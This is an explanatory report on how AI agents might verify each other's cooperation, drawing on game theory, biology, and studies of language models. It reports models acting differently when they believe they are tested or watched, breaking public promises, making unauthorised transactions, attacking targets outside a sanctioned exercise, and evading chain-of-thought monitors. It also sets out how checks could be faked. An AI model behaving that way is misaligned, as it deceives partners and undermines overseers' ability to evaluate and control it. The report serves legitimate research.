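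Hsu and Arnesen favour the explanation that the models misjudged the test's purpose. Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The study covers only six models from one company, and its tests are only approximately matched to real sessions.

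Some other models do behave differently when told they are being observed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blogger writing as peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a few days on this work, tested a single task, and calls it very tentative. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes a larger experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested monitoring, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

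A trial can therefore mislead B in both directions. An agent that cooperates in trials may defect in the real interaction, and one that defects in trials because it misunderstood them may have been a good partner. B can't correct for this by always assuming that an agent will behave somewhat worse in the real interaction than in trials, because the size and even the direction of the gap vary from model to model.

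### Asking the agent

B could also ask A what it will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested how far a language model's announcement can be trusted in games played once. They told each of nine models what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose privately. The six games had three to five players each. In one, each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. The players together earn the most if everyone contributes all their tokens, but each player earns more by holding back, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

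On average, the models broke the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates probably overstate how readily models betray a partner, because the models had not chosen the announcements themselves, were prompted to maximise their own payoff, and in many cases hurt nobody by breaking the announcement. They broke it 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. The lower rate is more relevant to B, because a player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains at the group's expense. In most models, the reasoning behind a broken announcement mostly showed little or no awareness of breaking it, so B could read that reasoning and find no plan to deceive.

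*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion experiment, let the models make their own promises. Five agents interacted for ten rounds and could remember earlier rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The researchers ran each setting 20 times. When all five agents used the same model, how often they broke their promises depended heavily on the game.

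| Model | A game with few breaches | A game with many breaches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so an honest announcement helps everyone coordinate. In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. A good record in one kind of game seems to be weak evidence of how an agent will act in another. If B has seen A keep its promises only when honesty benefited A, B has learned almost nothing about what A will do when it can get 3 by defecting.

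The models sometimes became more honest with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In the token game, GPT-5.2 broke nearly all of its announcements at first but 1% by the ninth round. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 became less honest, and the share of announcements it broke rose from 10% to more than 30%. Improvement over rounds doesn't help B in a game played once, because B meets A in the first round, when these models were often least honest.

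Agents that often broke their word didn't always do badly. Five Llama agents announced in almost every round that they would order the expensive dish, and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, while five GPT-5.2 agents, who broke their word about as often, earned 2.00. The Llama agents were cooperating, but anyone who took their announcements literally would have expected the opposite. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. This led to payoff differences that appeared in the first round and remained after ten rounds.

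The private plans were much more informative than the announcements. In the settings with the most breaches, more than 90% of the broken announcements came after a plan that already described the deviation. The protocol required each agent to write down what it intended to do, which may explain why these plans described deviations when the earlier finding was that models rarely mention breaking their word. Shi and colleagues caution that such a plan is generated text and may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. B would also need to see the plan, and A has no reason to show B a plan to defect.

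An instruction in A's prompt, unlike an announcement, is part of the program that runs, and OpenAI's tests give some idea of how reliably models follow one. In simulated workplaces designed to invite mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of tests, but in only 7.4% when its prompt included a policy on when to stop and ask the user. For Astra the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour in a real one could differ. A clear rule in a prompt therefore changes what a model does, sometimes a great deal, but the model doesn't follow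 it as reliably as a program executes a line of ordinary code.

### Looking inside the model

If B has A's genuine weights, it can run the model and read the output, and it can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers used simple classifiers to detect evaluation awareness in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Researchers can also *steer* a model by changing its activations as it runs to strengthen or weaken a particular signal. B could try to suppress A's awareness of being in a trial and see whether A still cooperates.

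*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it voiced awareness of being tested less often. They did the same to Opus 4.6, and according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions. Either the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better than it was, or the steering had damaged something useful. Anthropic raised the second possibility itself, since a model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is in a test. Steering also had less effect on awareness that the model didn't voice.

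These methods work best when researchers know what they are looking for. Many models represent the concept "this is a test" in a way that people can find. A rule to defect on a particular input may be harder to find, and the backdoor proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues give reason to doubt that any method will always find one.

Reading the chain of thought is easier, but it seems to be getting less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Astra also does much more without writing any reasoning.

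### Letting simple code decide

Another way to narrow the gap is to have a language model write a short program that chooses A's move, and to disclose that program instead of the model. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) recommends this approach because people and other programs can inspect and test such code, and in some cases formally verify it.

They first tested whether models can read strategic code. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 human-written programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without the programs' telltale names and comments, and 84% of the time when every name was gibberish. Models did worse on programs that use randomness. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are probably out of date.

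Even with a much higher score, B could not be sure what the agent will do. The 88% is an average over programs that nobody wrote to fool the reader, and an owner who wants to exploit B can look for a program among the other 12%. B would also need to predict how the program treats B, which is harder than predicting how it treats a player that always cooperates.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs against each other. Before each of ten rounds, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped, including through misleading code. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often, but they didn't do substantially better than them. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on reading code,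 although the evidence comes from one model and two games. In simulations of which types would spread through a population, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and persist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both.

The programs also examined the opponent's code less after the first round, and later programs mostly responded to how the opponent had played. A single Prisoner's Dilemma has no such history, so B would have only the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not formally verify any of the programs, and they list as an open question whether code written by language models can meet machine-checked safety proofs.

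Short programs suit the Prisoner's Dilemma because the only moves are "cooperate" and "defect". In a real agreement, someone has to judge whether the other side delivered what it owed, or whether an unexpected event excuses a delay. A twenty-line program can't make that judgement, so it would have to call a language model. B could then prove how the program responds to each possible output from the model, but would still have to predict which output the model will produce.

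## Can an agent fake the marks of a cooperator?

Predicting A's move from its code or weights is hard, so B might instead look for a mark that cooperators have and defectors lack. B would not need to know how A works, only that A has the mark. This fails if defectors can get the mark too. Biologists and economists worked on this problem long before anyone studied it in programs.

### Green beards

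In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton imagined a gene that could recognise copies of itself in other individuals. Richard Dawkins named the idea the green-beard effect in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. *Selfish genetic elements* (2018) lists the three effects that define such a gene: a visible label, the ability to recognise the label in others, and altruism towards those who have it. The gene can spread even though helping reduces the helper's own reproduction, because the recipients also carry it.

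A mutant with the green beard but not the altruism receives help and gives none, so it does better still, and natural selection favours it. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* (2019) gives the usual conclusion that green beards should be rare, because a single gene, or several very closely linked ones, must produce both the label and the help.

Biologists have since found a few green-beard genes. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (2026) describes a gene for a surface protein that makes yeast cells clump together, which protects them from stress. The protein is both the label and the help, so a cell can't display it without helping to hold the clump together. Cells without the gene still harmed the others when the two kinds grew together, but they didn't do it by faking the label.

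The label and the response are easier to separate in the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. Its cells gather into a body in which some become spores and others form a stalk that supports the spores. One protein acts as the label, and a second, made by a different gene, detects it. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) mixed normal cells with mutants that lacked the detector. The mutants produced more spores, and the normal cells ended up in the stalk more often. When the mutants instead had an overactive detector, the mutants ended up in the stalk.

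### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, applied a similar idea to populations of players. Suppose everyone in a population defects and gets 0. A few mutants appear who give a signal before they play, cooperate with anyone who gives the same signal, and defect against everyone else. If they make up 10% of the population and pairs form at random, a mutant meets another mutant 10% of the time and gets 2, and otherwise gets 0. Its average is 0.2, which is better than the defectors' 0, so the mutants spread, and their average rises as they become more common.

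Then a second mutant appears, which gives the signal and always defects. Defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so this mimic earns 1 more than a handshaker would against every partner who gives the signal, and the same against everyone else. The mimics replace the handshakers until hardly any are left to exploit, and the average payoff falls back to 0. Robson concluded that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma a signal like this can produce cooperation only temporarily.

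*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) examines what happens next when sending the signal can lower the sender's payoff. Once mimics have taken over, the signal no longer brings them any benefit, so defectors who don't send it can replace them. Cooperators with a different handshake can then arise, and the cycle repeats. Wiseman and Yilankaya found that as mutations become very rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average, although in the 2001 journal version they claim only "a positive fraction of the time". In their simulations, cooperation could last a long time, especially when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and the gain from defecting against a cooperator was small.

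So a mark that anyone can copy still has some value until somebody copies it. In these models, copying requires a chance mutation, but a programmer who learns how a handshake works can write a mimic within hours.

### Why cheats and honest people coexist

A signal might last longer if people couldn't easily control it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience. A blush can embarrass someone by exposing a lie, but a person known to blush can get into deals that depend on trust. In Frank's model, honest people and opportunists both give off signals of their character, but the signals overlap, so some opportunists look more honest than some honest people. Looking more closely helps tell them apart, but it takes effort.

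In a simplified version with the payoffs of this Prisoner's Dilemma, anyone can refuse to deal and get 0, and a check that lowers the checker's payoff by 0.5 reliably identifies an honest partner. An honest person who checks gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. One who deals with strangers without checking gets 2 from honest ones and −1 from opportunists.

If 95% of people are honest, dealing without checking yields 1.85 on average, more than the 1.5 from checking, so nobody checks. Opportunists then average 2.85 and become more common. If only half are honest, dealing without checking yields just 0.5, so honest people check and get 1.5. Opportunists then can't find an honest partner, so they get 0 and become rarer. From either starting point, the population moves towards the share of honest people at which checking and not checking yield the same, which here is five in six.

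The mixture persists because honest people stop checking when opportunists are rare and start again when opportunists are common. In this example, the share of opportunists is one third of the payoff lost by checking. Reducing that loss from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the opportunists from one in six to one in thirty, but they disappear only if checking involves no loss.

Frank later wrote a book that extends the argument to other emotions. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the book's claim that guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and that anger makes them punish cheats even when they lose by doing so. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (2021) objects that emotional markers face the same threat as green beards, since a mutation could keep the outward sign and remove the good behaviour. Frank's argument therefore depends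 on the blush and the conscience being hard to separate. That may be true of people, but nothing similar links a language model's sincere tone to what it does next.

### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes whichever action benefits it most. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, even when it could gain by cheating them. Constrained maximisers would do better if everyone could see everyone else's disposition, because only they would find partners, but they would do worse if dispositions were hidden. Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty.

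Let *r* be the share of constrained agents in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained agent meets a straightforward one, it gets exploited with probability *q*. All other meetings end in mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, the averages are:

- constrained agent: 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward agent: 3*rq*

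Constraint is the better policy if the first is larger, which simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*). If half the population is constrained, agents must be more than twice as likely to recognise a fellow cooperator as to be fooled by a cheat. If only a tenth is constrained, they must be more than six times as likely.

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, constrained agents do better than unconstrained ones whenever they make up more than one sixth of the population. Above that level they do better and better as they become more common, and below it they die out. Unlike Frank's population, this one has no stable mixture of the two, because *p* and *q* are fixed, whereas Frank's honest people check others more carefully when there are more cheats.

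Gauthier's condition cannot be met if straightforward agents learn to look exactly like constrained ones. In that case *q* rises until it equals *p*, and the ratio is 1, which is too low however many constrained agents there are. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* reaches a similar conclusion about players who choose the action they would want everyone to choose. They have an advantage over self-interested players as long as they can identify whom they are playing. Otherwise, selection favours the self-interested players.

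### Family membership and keys

The copy-matching program uses a very demanding mark, the whole text of the other program. Like the yeast's sticky protein, this mark can't be separated from the behaviour as long as the agent faithfully runs the code it discloses, because that code determines its move.

Most marks an AI agent could show contain much less information. Two agents may know only that they run on models from the same family. Duclaux and colleagues represent this kind of partial knowledge by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. If agent B's program learns only agent A's model family, A's owner can change A's prompt from cooperating to defecting without changing the distribution B's program receives. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving programs more information about each other increased both the cooperation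 possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that spread through a simulated population. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a reason to control how much agents know about each other, since the agents may be cooperating against the people who oversee them.

A group can make its membership very hard to fake by giving each member a private key. To check that A is a member, B sends A a new random number, A signs it with its key, and B checks the signature against a public list. An outsider can't produce the signature, and a recording of an earlier exchange is useless because the number changes every time. But the signature doesn't guarantee how A will act next. A member can still sign after its owner installs a defecting program, like the agents with swapped models in Nguyen and Husain's simulation. Anyone who borrows or steals a member's key can also sign.

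B can still learn something from an agent's membership if the group inspects members before issuing keys and withdraws cheaters' keys. B is then relying on the group's inspections, and the key only shows which agents were inspected.

### Cooperating with whoever is similar enough

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies a mark that contains less information than a full text but still depends on behaviour. Each agent sees a single number, a noisy measure of how different the two agents' policies are. The paper's main example is this report's Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 added to every payoff, which doesn't change anyone's incentives.

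Each owner chooses a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each agent. Suppose A's threshold is 0.5 and B's is 0.75. The gap is 0.25, so A cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time. B cooperates if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

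In this game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and the other agent gains 3. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both agents always cooperate, for a payoff of 2 each. Suppose A's owner lowers A's threshold to 0.8 to defect more often. The gap becomes 0.2. A cooperates only 60% of the time, but B also sees a larger number and cooperates only 80% of the time. A now gets 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8, which is 0.2 less than before.

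If A lowers its threshold slightly, its own cooperation falls for two reasons, because the threshold is lower and the number A sees is higher. B's cooperation falls by half as much. A therefore gains nothing by cheating when the recipient of cooperation gains at least twice as much as the giver loses. Here the recipient gains three times as much. With this evenly spread noise, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, including low ones at which the agents rarely cooperate. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

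How often agents cooperate also depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise is bell-shaped and cooperation is worth exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, the equilibrium threshold can't be higher than the most common noise value, so each agent cooperates at most half the time.

The paper also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. It used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are each a mathematical function that the network has to approximate. Two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first practised cooperating with copies of itself and defecting against random networks. Of these, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, where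 mutual defection gives −5 and full cooperation gives −1. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the practice stage but then partly unlearned it. The paper also warns that practising against random networks may not prepare an agent for an opponent trained to be uncooperative.

These results depend on a number that changes when a policy changes. The paper assumes that the number is credible and suggests that a mediator might supply it. If the number is the same whatever the policies are, the only equilibria are those of the original game, so both agents defect.

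### Language models and similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar each was to the other player, as a percentage, before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, and never at higher scores.

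The models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation as the best choice for themselves, on the grounds that choosing to cooperate makes mutual cooperation more likely if the other player is likely to make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turn this into an equilibrium concept in which a similar player changes its move along with yours with probability *b*. With the payoffs used here, defecting against a cooperator gains nothing if 3(1 − *b*) ≤ 2, which holds when *b* is at least one third.

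Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone should reason like this. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the other player's choice. Under *causal decision theory*, it should ignore any correlation that its choice doesn't cause, and so defect. The threshold example avoids the dispute because picking a less cooperative policy changes the number, which causes the other agent to respond. The dispute still applies to a score calculated last week, because A can't change that score by defecting today.

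The models also paid little attention to where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told them it came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests, exam questions, die rolls and coin tosses. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that a score based on dice or coins meant nothing, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. A defector could exploit such models by announcing a high score, and Kundu and colleagues caution against using signals that nobody can verify.

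Letting the models judge similarity for themselves didn't solve the problem. When they read another model's answers and reasoning, they usually rated that model as highly similar to themselves, even on a set of very hard exam questions where a direct comparison found little agreement between the models' answers.

### What faking has to cost

Suppose B cooperates with any agent that has a certain mark. An honest A with the mark cooperates and gets R = 2, while a dishonest A defects and gets T = 3, minus any extra payoff it must give up to have the mark while defecting. A therefore does better by faking the mark if that extra loss is less than T − R = 1.

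Lowering honest and dishonest agents' payoffs by the same amount makes no difference to this comparison. If the secret handshake takes 0.5 from each agent's payoff, a handshaker gets 1.5 from another handshaker and a mimic gets 2.5, so the mimic is still ahead by 1. This is why making the handshake reduce payoffs did not protect it in Wiseman and Yilankaya's model. The mark also need not reduce an honest agent's payoff at all. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows that animal signals can be honest without reducing the sender's payoff in equilibrium, even when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. The penalty that a dishonest sender would face keeps such a signal honest.

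A member of a group can sign with the group's key and then defect with no extra effort. An agent that shows the copy-matching program but runs another has to get a false disclosure past B, which may take no more effort than storing a second file. It takes more if the agent also has to forge evidence about what its machine is running.

A mark that B can safely rely on in small deals may still be worth faking in a large one. If every payoff in the game were a hundred times larger, A would gain 100 instead of 1 by defecting on a cooperator, while forging the mark might take no more effort than before.

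## How much doubt can conditional cooperation survive?

In Tennenholtz's model, each program is given the exact program it is playing against. B can't be certain of A's program, because a forged disclosure, a hidden process or a late update is always possible. B can still cooperate despite some doubt, and how much depends on the payoffs. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, simple arithmetic gives a first answer. The thresholds in the next three parts come from a simple model made for this reference, not from a published source.

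### How sure B has to be

Suppose A discloses a program that cooperates exactly when B does, and B assigns probability *p* to A being faithful. If A is not faithful, it defects whatever B does.

If B cooperates, it gets 2 from a faithful A and −1 from an unfaithful one, which averages 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1. If B defects, it gets 0 either way, because a faithful A reads B's program and defects too, and an unfaithful A defects anyway. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3*p* − 1 ≥ 0, or *p* ≥ 1/3. For other payoffs the condition is *p* ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

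B can do better by cooperating even if it thinks A is probably a cheat, because B stands to gain 2 and lose only 1. If being exploited were much worse, say S = −20, the threshold would rise to 20/22, or about 0.909.

These thresholds hold only if A's program responds to B's defection. If A had disclosed a program that always cooperates, B would get an average of 3*p* by defecting and still get 3*p* − 1 by cooperating, so defecting would be better by 1 at every value of *p*, even when *p* = 1. B's reason to cooperate is that it would lose A's cooperation by defecting, not that it is certain A will cooperate.

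The same problem arises if A's program is conditional but B can get it to cooperate by making a false disclosure. B can then defect while A still cooperates, so defection dominates again. Mutual cooperation therefore requires both that B is confident in A and that A can check B.

### How good a check has to be

A's owner decides whether A is faithful, so B also needs to know when being faithful gives A a higher payoff. Suppose B checks A before the game, cooperates if A passes and defects if it fails. The check rejects an unfaithful agent with probability *d*, the detection rate, and a faithful one with probability *f*, the false rejection rate. Faking faithfulness lowers A's payoff by *k*, for example because forging evidence takes effort. Suppose also that A's program receives the result and defects if B has rejected it, so a rejected agent gets P = 0.

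A faithful A gets 2 whenever it passes, which averages 2(1 − *f*). An unfaithful A gets 3 whenever it passes, which averages 3(1 − *d*) − *k*. In general, faithfulness pays when

(1 − *f*)(R − P) ≥ (1 − *d*)(T − P) − *k*.

With *f* = 0.05 and *k* = 0, this requires *d* to be at least about 0.37. A check that misses six out of ten fakes can still make honesty the better policy, because a successful fake earns A only 1 more than honesty would, while a failed one loses A the 2 it could have had.

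When faking takes no resources, the condition requires only that unfaithful agents pass at most two thirds as often as faithful ones. A check that catches half of all fakes but also rejects 30% of faithful agents fails this condition, because faithful agents then average a payoff of 1.4 and unfaithful ones 1.5. So B can't make faithfulness the better choice just by rejecting more agents of both kinds.

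The required detection rate rises with the temptation. If T were 10 instead of 3, *d* would have to be about 0.81. Making faking harder lowers the required rate, but only when the stakes are small. With *k* = 0.5 and the usual payoffs, a detection rate of 0.2 is enough. If all four payoffs were a hundred times larger with the same *k*, the required rate would be back at about 0.37.

S does not appear in this condition. When B's loss from being exploited grows from 1 to 20, A's owner loses nothing extra, so the larger loss makes B more careful but does not make A more honest.

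*d* is the hardest number to obtain because it has to be measured against the best fake that A's owner can make. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprinting test had a detection rate of 0.95 in their own trial, but the rate would be close to 0 against an owner who used the disclosed model to answer every fingerprinting question and another model to choose the move.

### What a passed check tells B

Before the check, B assigns some probability, called the *prior*, to A being faithful. Bayes' rule shows how B should update it if A passes. Suppose half of 1,000 agents like A are faithful, and the check has *f* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.9. Then 475 of the 500 faithful agents pass, as do 50 of the 500 unfaithful ones. An agent that passes is therefore faithful with probability 475/525, or about 0.905.

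With S = −1, this probability is far above the threshold of 1/3, and B gains about 1.71 on average by cooperating. With S = −20, it is just below the threshold of 0.909, and B would lose about 0.1 on average by cooperating. B should then refuse, even though the other agent has passed a fairly good check and is very probably honest.

How much B has to trust A in advance also depends on the stakes. With S = −1, this check is good enough even if only one agent in twenty is faithful, because exactly a third of those that pass will be faithful. With S = −20, B needs a prior of about 0.51 that A is faithful.

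If the two checks err independently, a second check with the same error rates would raise the probability from 0.905 to about 0.989, which is enough even for S = −20. But if both rely on the same altered compiler, or on the same hash that A's machine reports about itself, a fake that passes one will pass the other. B therefore gains more from adding a different kind of check than from repeating the first.

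In this model, a good enough check can make up for any prior above zero, but that isn't true in every game. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race that ends in ruin unless the players stop, and in which a player may be a "crazy type". Below a certain level of initial trust, every equilibrium ends in ruin, even if the players can observe each other perfectly.

### Programs that act on a belief

So far B has doubted only whether A is faithful. But a program may face any of many possible opponents and have some evidence about which one it has met. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls program games a natural model of dealings between AI agents, because such agents could be more transparent to each other than people are. Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when that transparency is only partial.

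B's program receives a belief about A's program instead of the program itself. The belief gives a probability for each program that A might have submitted. A *transparency map* determines which belief B's program receives for each program A could submit. Under full transparency, the belief puts 100% on A's actual program. Under no transparency, B's program receives the same belief whatever A submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the original game.

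DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will, needs a small change to act on beliefs about which program it faces. The new version adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents that DupocBot would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, the *caution parameter*. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to DupocBot, 0.2 to a program that always cooperates and 0.1 to one that always defects. DupocBot would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.9. The new version cooperates if its caution parameter is 0.8 and defects if it is 1.

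Caution has much the same role here as the threshold for *p* above. An owner who wanted the best average payoff would set caution near 1/3 with the usual payoffs and near 0.91 with S = −20. Duclaux and colleagues give every program the same caution and then vary it, rather than deriving it from the payoffs.

The belief-reading version of DupocBot can be exploited, unlike the original. It has proofs only about possible opponents, and its actual opponent may not be among those it counted as cooperators.

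### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues also identify a condition under which partial information achieves nothing. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any move the player wants, there is a substitute program that makes that move and looks the same to the other side. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A has undetectable deviations only if, for every cooperative program it could submit, there is a defecting one that gives B's program exactly the same belief.

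If both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria yield only the pure equilibrium outcomes of the original game. To see why, suppose that programs A and B are in equilibrium, but A could have made a better move against B's move. A's owner could then submit a substitute that makes the better move and leaves B with the same belief as before. B would still make the same move, so A's owner would gain. But nobody can gain by switching programs in an equilibrium, so A's move must already have been a best reply to B's. The same argument applies to B, so the two moves are best replies to each other and therefore form an equilibrium of the original game.

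Every pure equilibrium of the original game survives, because owners can submit programs that ignore their input. An owner who switches programs then changes only their own move, which can't raise their payoff.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, even if just one player has undetectable deviations, meaning it can change its move without the other noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such a player always makes its best reply in a pure equilibrium. If A is that player, A defects, however readable B is. B must then defect too, because a program that always defects guarantees B at least 0, while cooperating with a defector gets it −1.

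The theorem applies directly to false disclosure. The file that A shows is one part of what A's owner submits, and the code that runs is another. If B sees only the file, A's owner can change the running code in any way without changing B's evidence. The theorem assumes that this substitution doesn't itself lower A's payoff. If it lowered the payoff by more than 1, A could still prefer to be faithful.

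Duclaux and colleagues compare their result with a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström on contracts in which one party can't see the other's effort. Holmström showed that an extra signal can improve such a contract only if it adds information about what the person did. A signed certificate that stays valid after A's owner swaps the model adds no such information.

Black-box testing, in which B only sends inputs and reads outputs, fails in the same way if A's owner changes the program's behavior only on inputs that B doesn't test. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if a program can't tell a test from the real interaction, and they connect this with evaluation awareness.

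Current language models recognise tests often but not always, so a model that defects whenever it classifies an interaction as real will sometimes defect during a test. Suppose it misclassifies one test in ten as real, independently each time. Five tests would then catch it with probability 0.41, slightly above the 0.37 at which faithfulness becomes the better choice. But if the tests are similar, the model may recognise all of them by the same feature, and five tests would then be little more likely to catch it than one.

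### How much transparency was enough in one experiment

The theorem doesn't cover the cases between full transparency and undetectable deviations, so Duclaux and colleagues computed what happens in them for a set of eight programs, using the same payoffs as here. Two of the programs always make the same move. Four simulate the opponent, for example by running it against a program that always cooperates and copying what it does. The other two, DupocBot and its mirror image CupodBot, search for proofs. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect.

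Each program received a belief that gave the most probability to the programs most similar to its actual opponent. *Behavioural* signals measure similarity by comparing how two programs act against each of the eight, and *syntactic* signals by comparing the structure of their source code. The transparency level is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 provides about as much information as one and a half answers.

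The researchers varied transparency in steps of 0.01. At each level they computed all the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. They found a sharp threshold for each level of caution. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

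| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural signals | Transparency needed, syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below these thresholds, almost all populations ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of low transparency, populations with behavioural signals instead kept cycling without settling, and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population that could reach full cooperation ended in it.

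At a caution of 0.5, very little information was enough for cooperation. The last row follows almost directly from how the researchers built the signals, so it is less discouraging than it looks. Short of full transparency, every belief assigns at least a small probability to the program that always defects. At a caution of 1, DupocBot requires certainty to cooperate, so even that small probability makes it defect.

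Syntactic signals needed less transparency than the other kind up to a caution of 0.7, but more at 0.8 and 0.9. So the kind of information matters as well as the amount. Two signals can remove the same amount of uncertainty while confusing different pairs of programs, and B suffers most from a signal that confuses cooperators with defectors.

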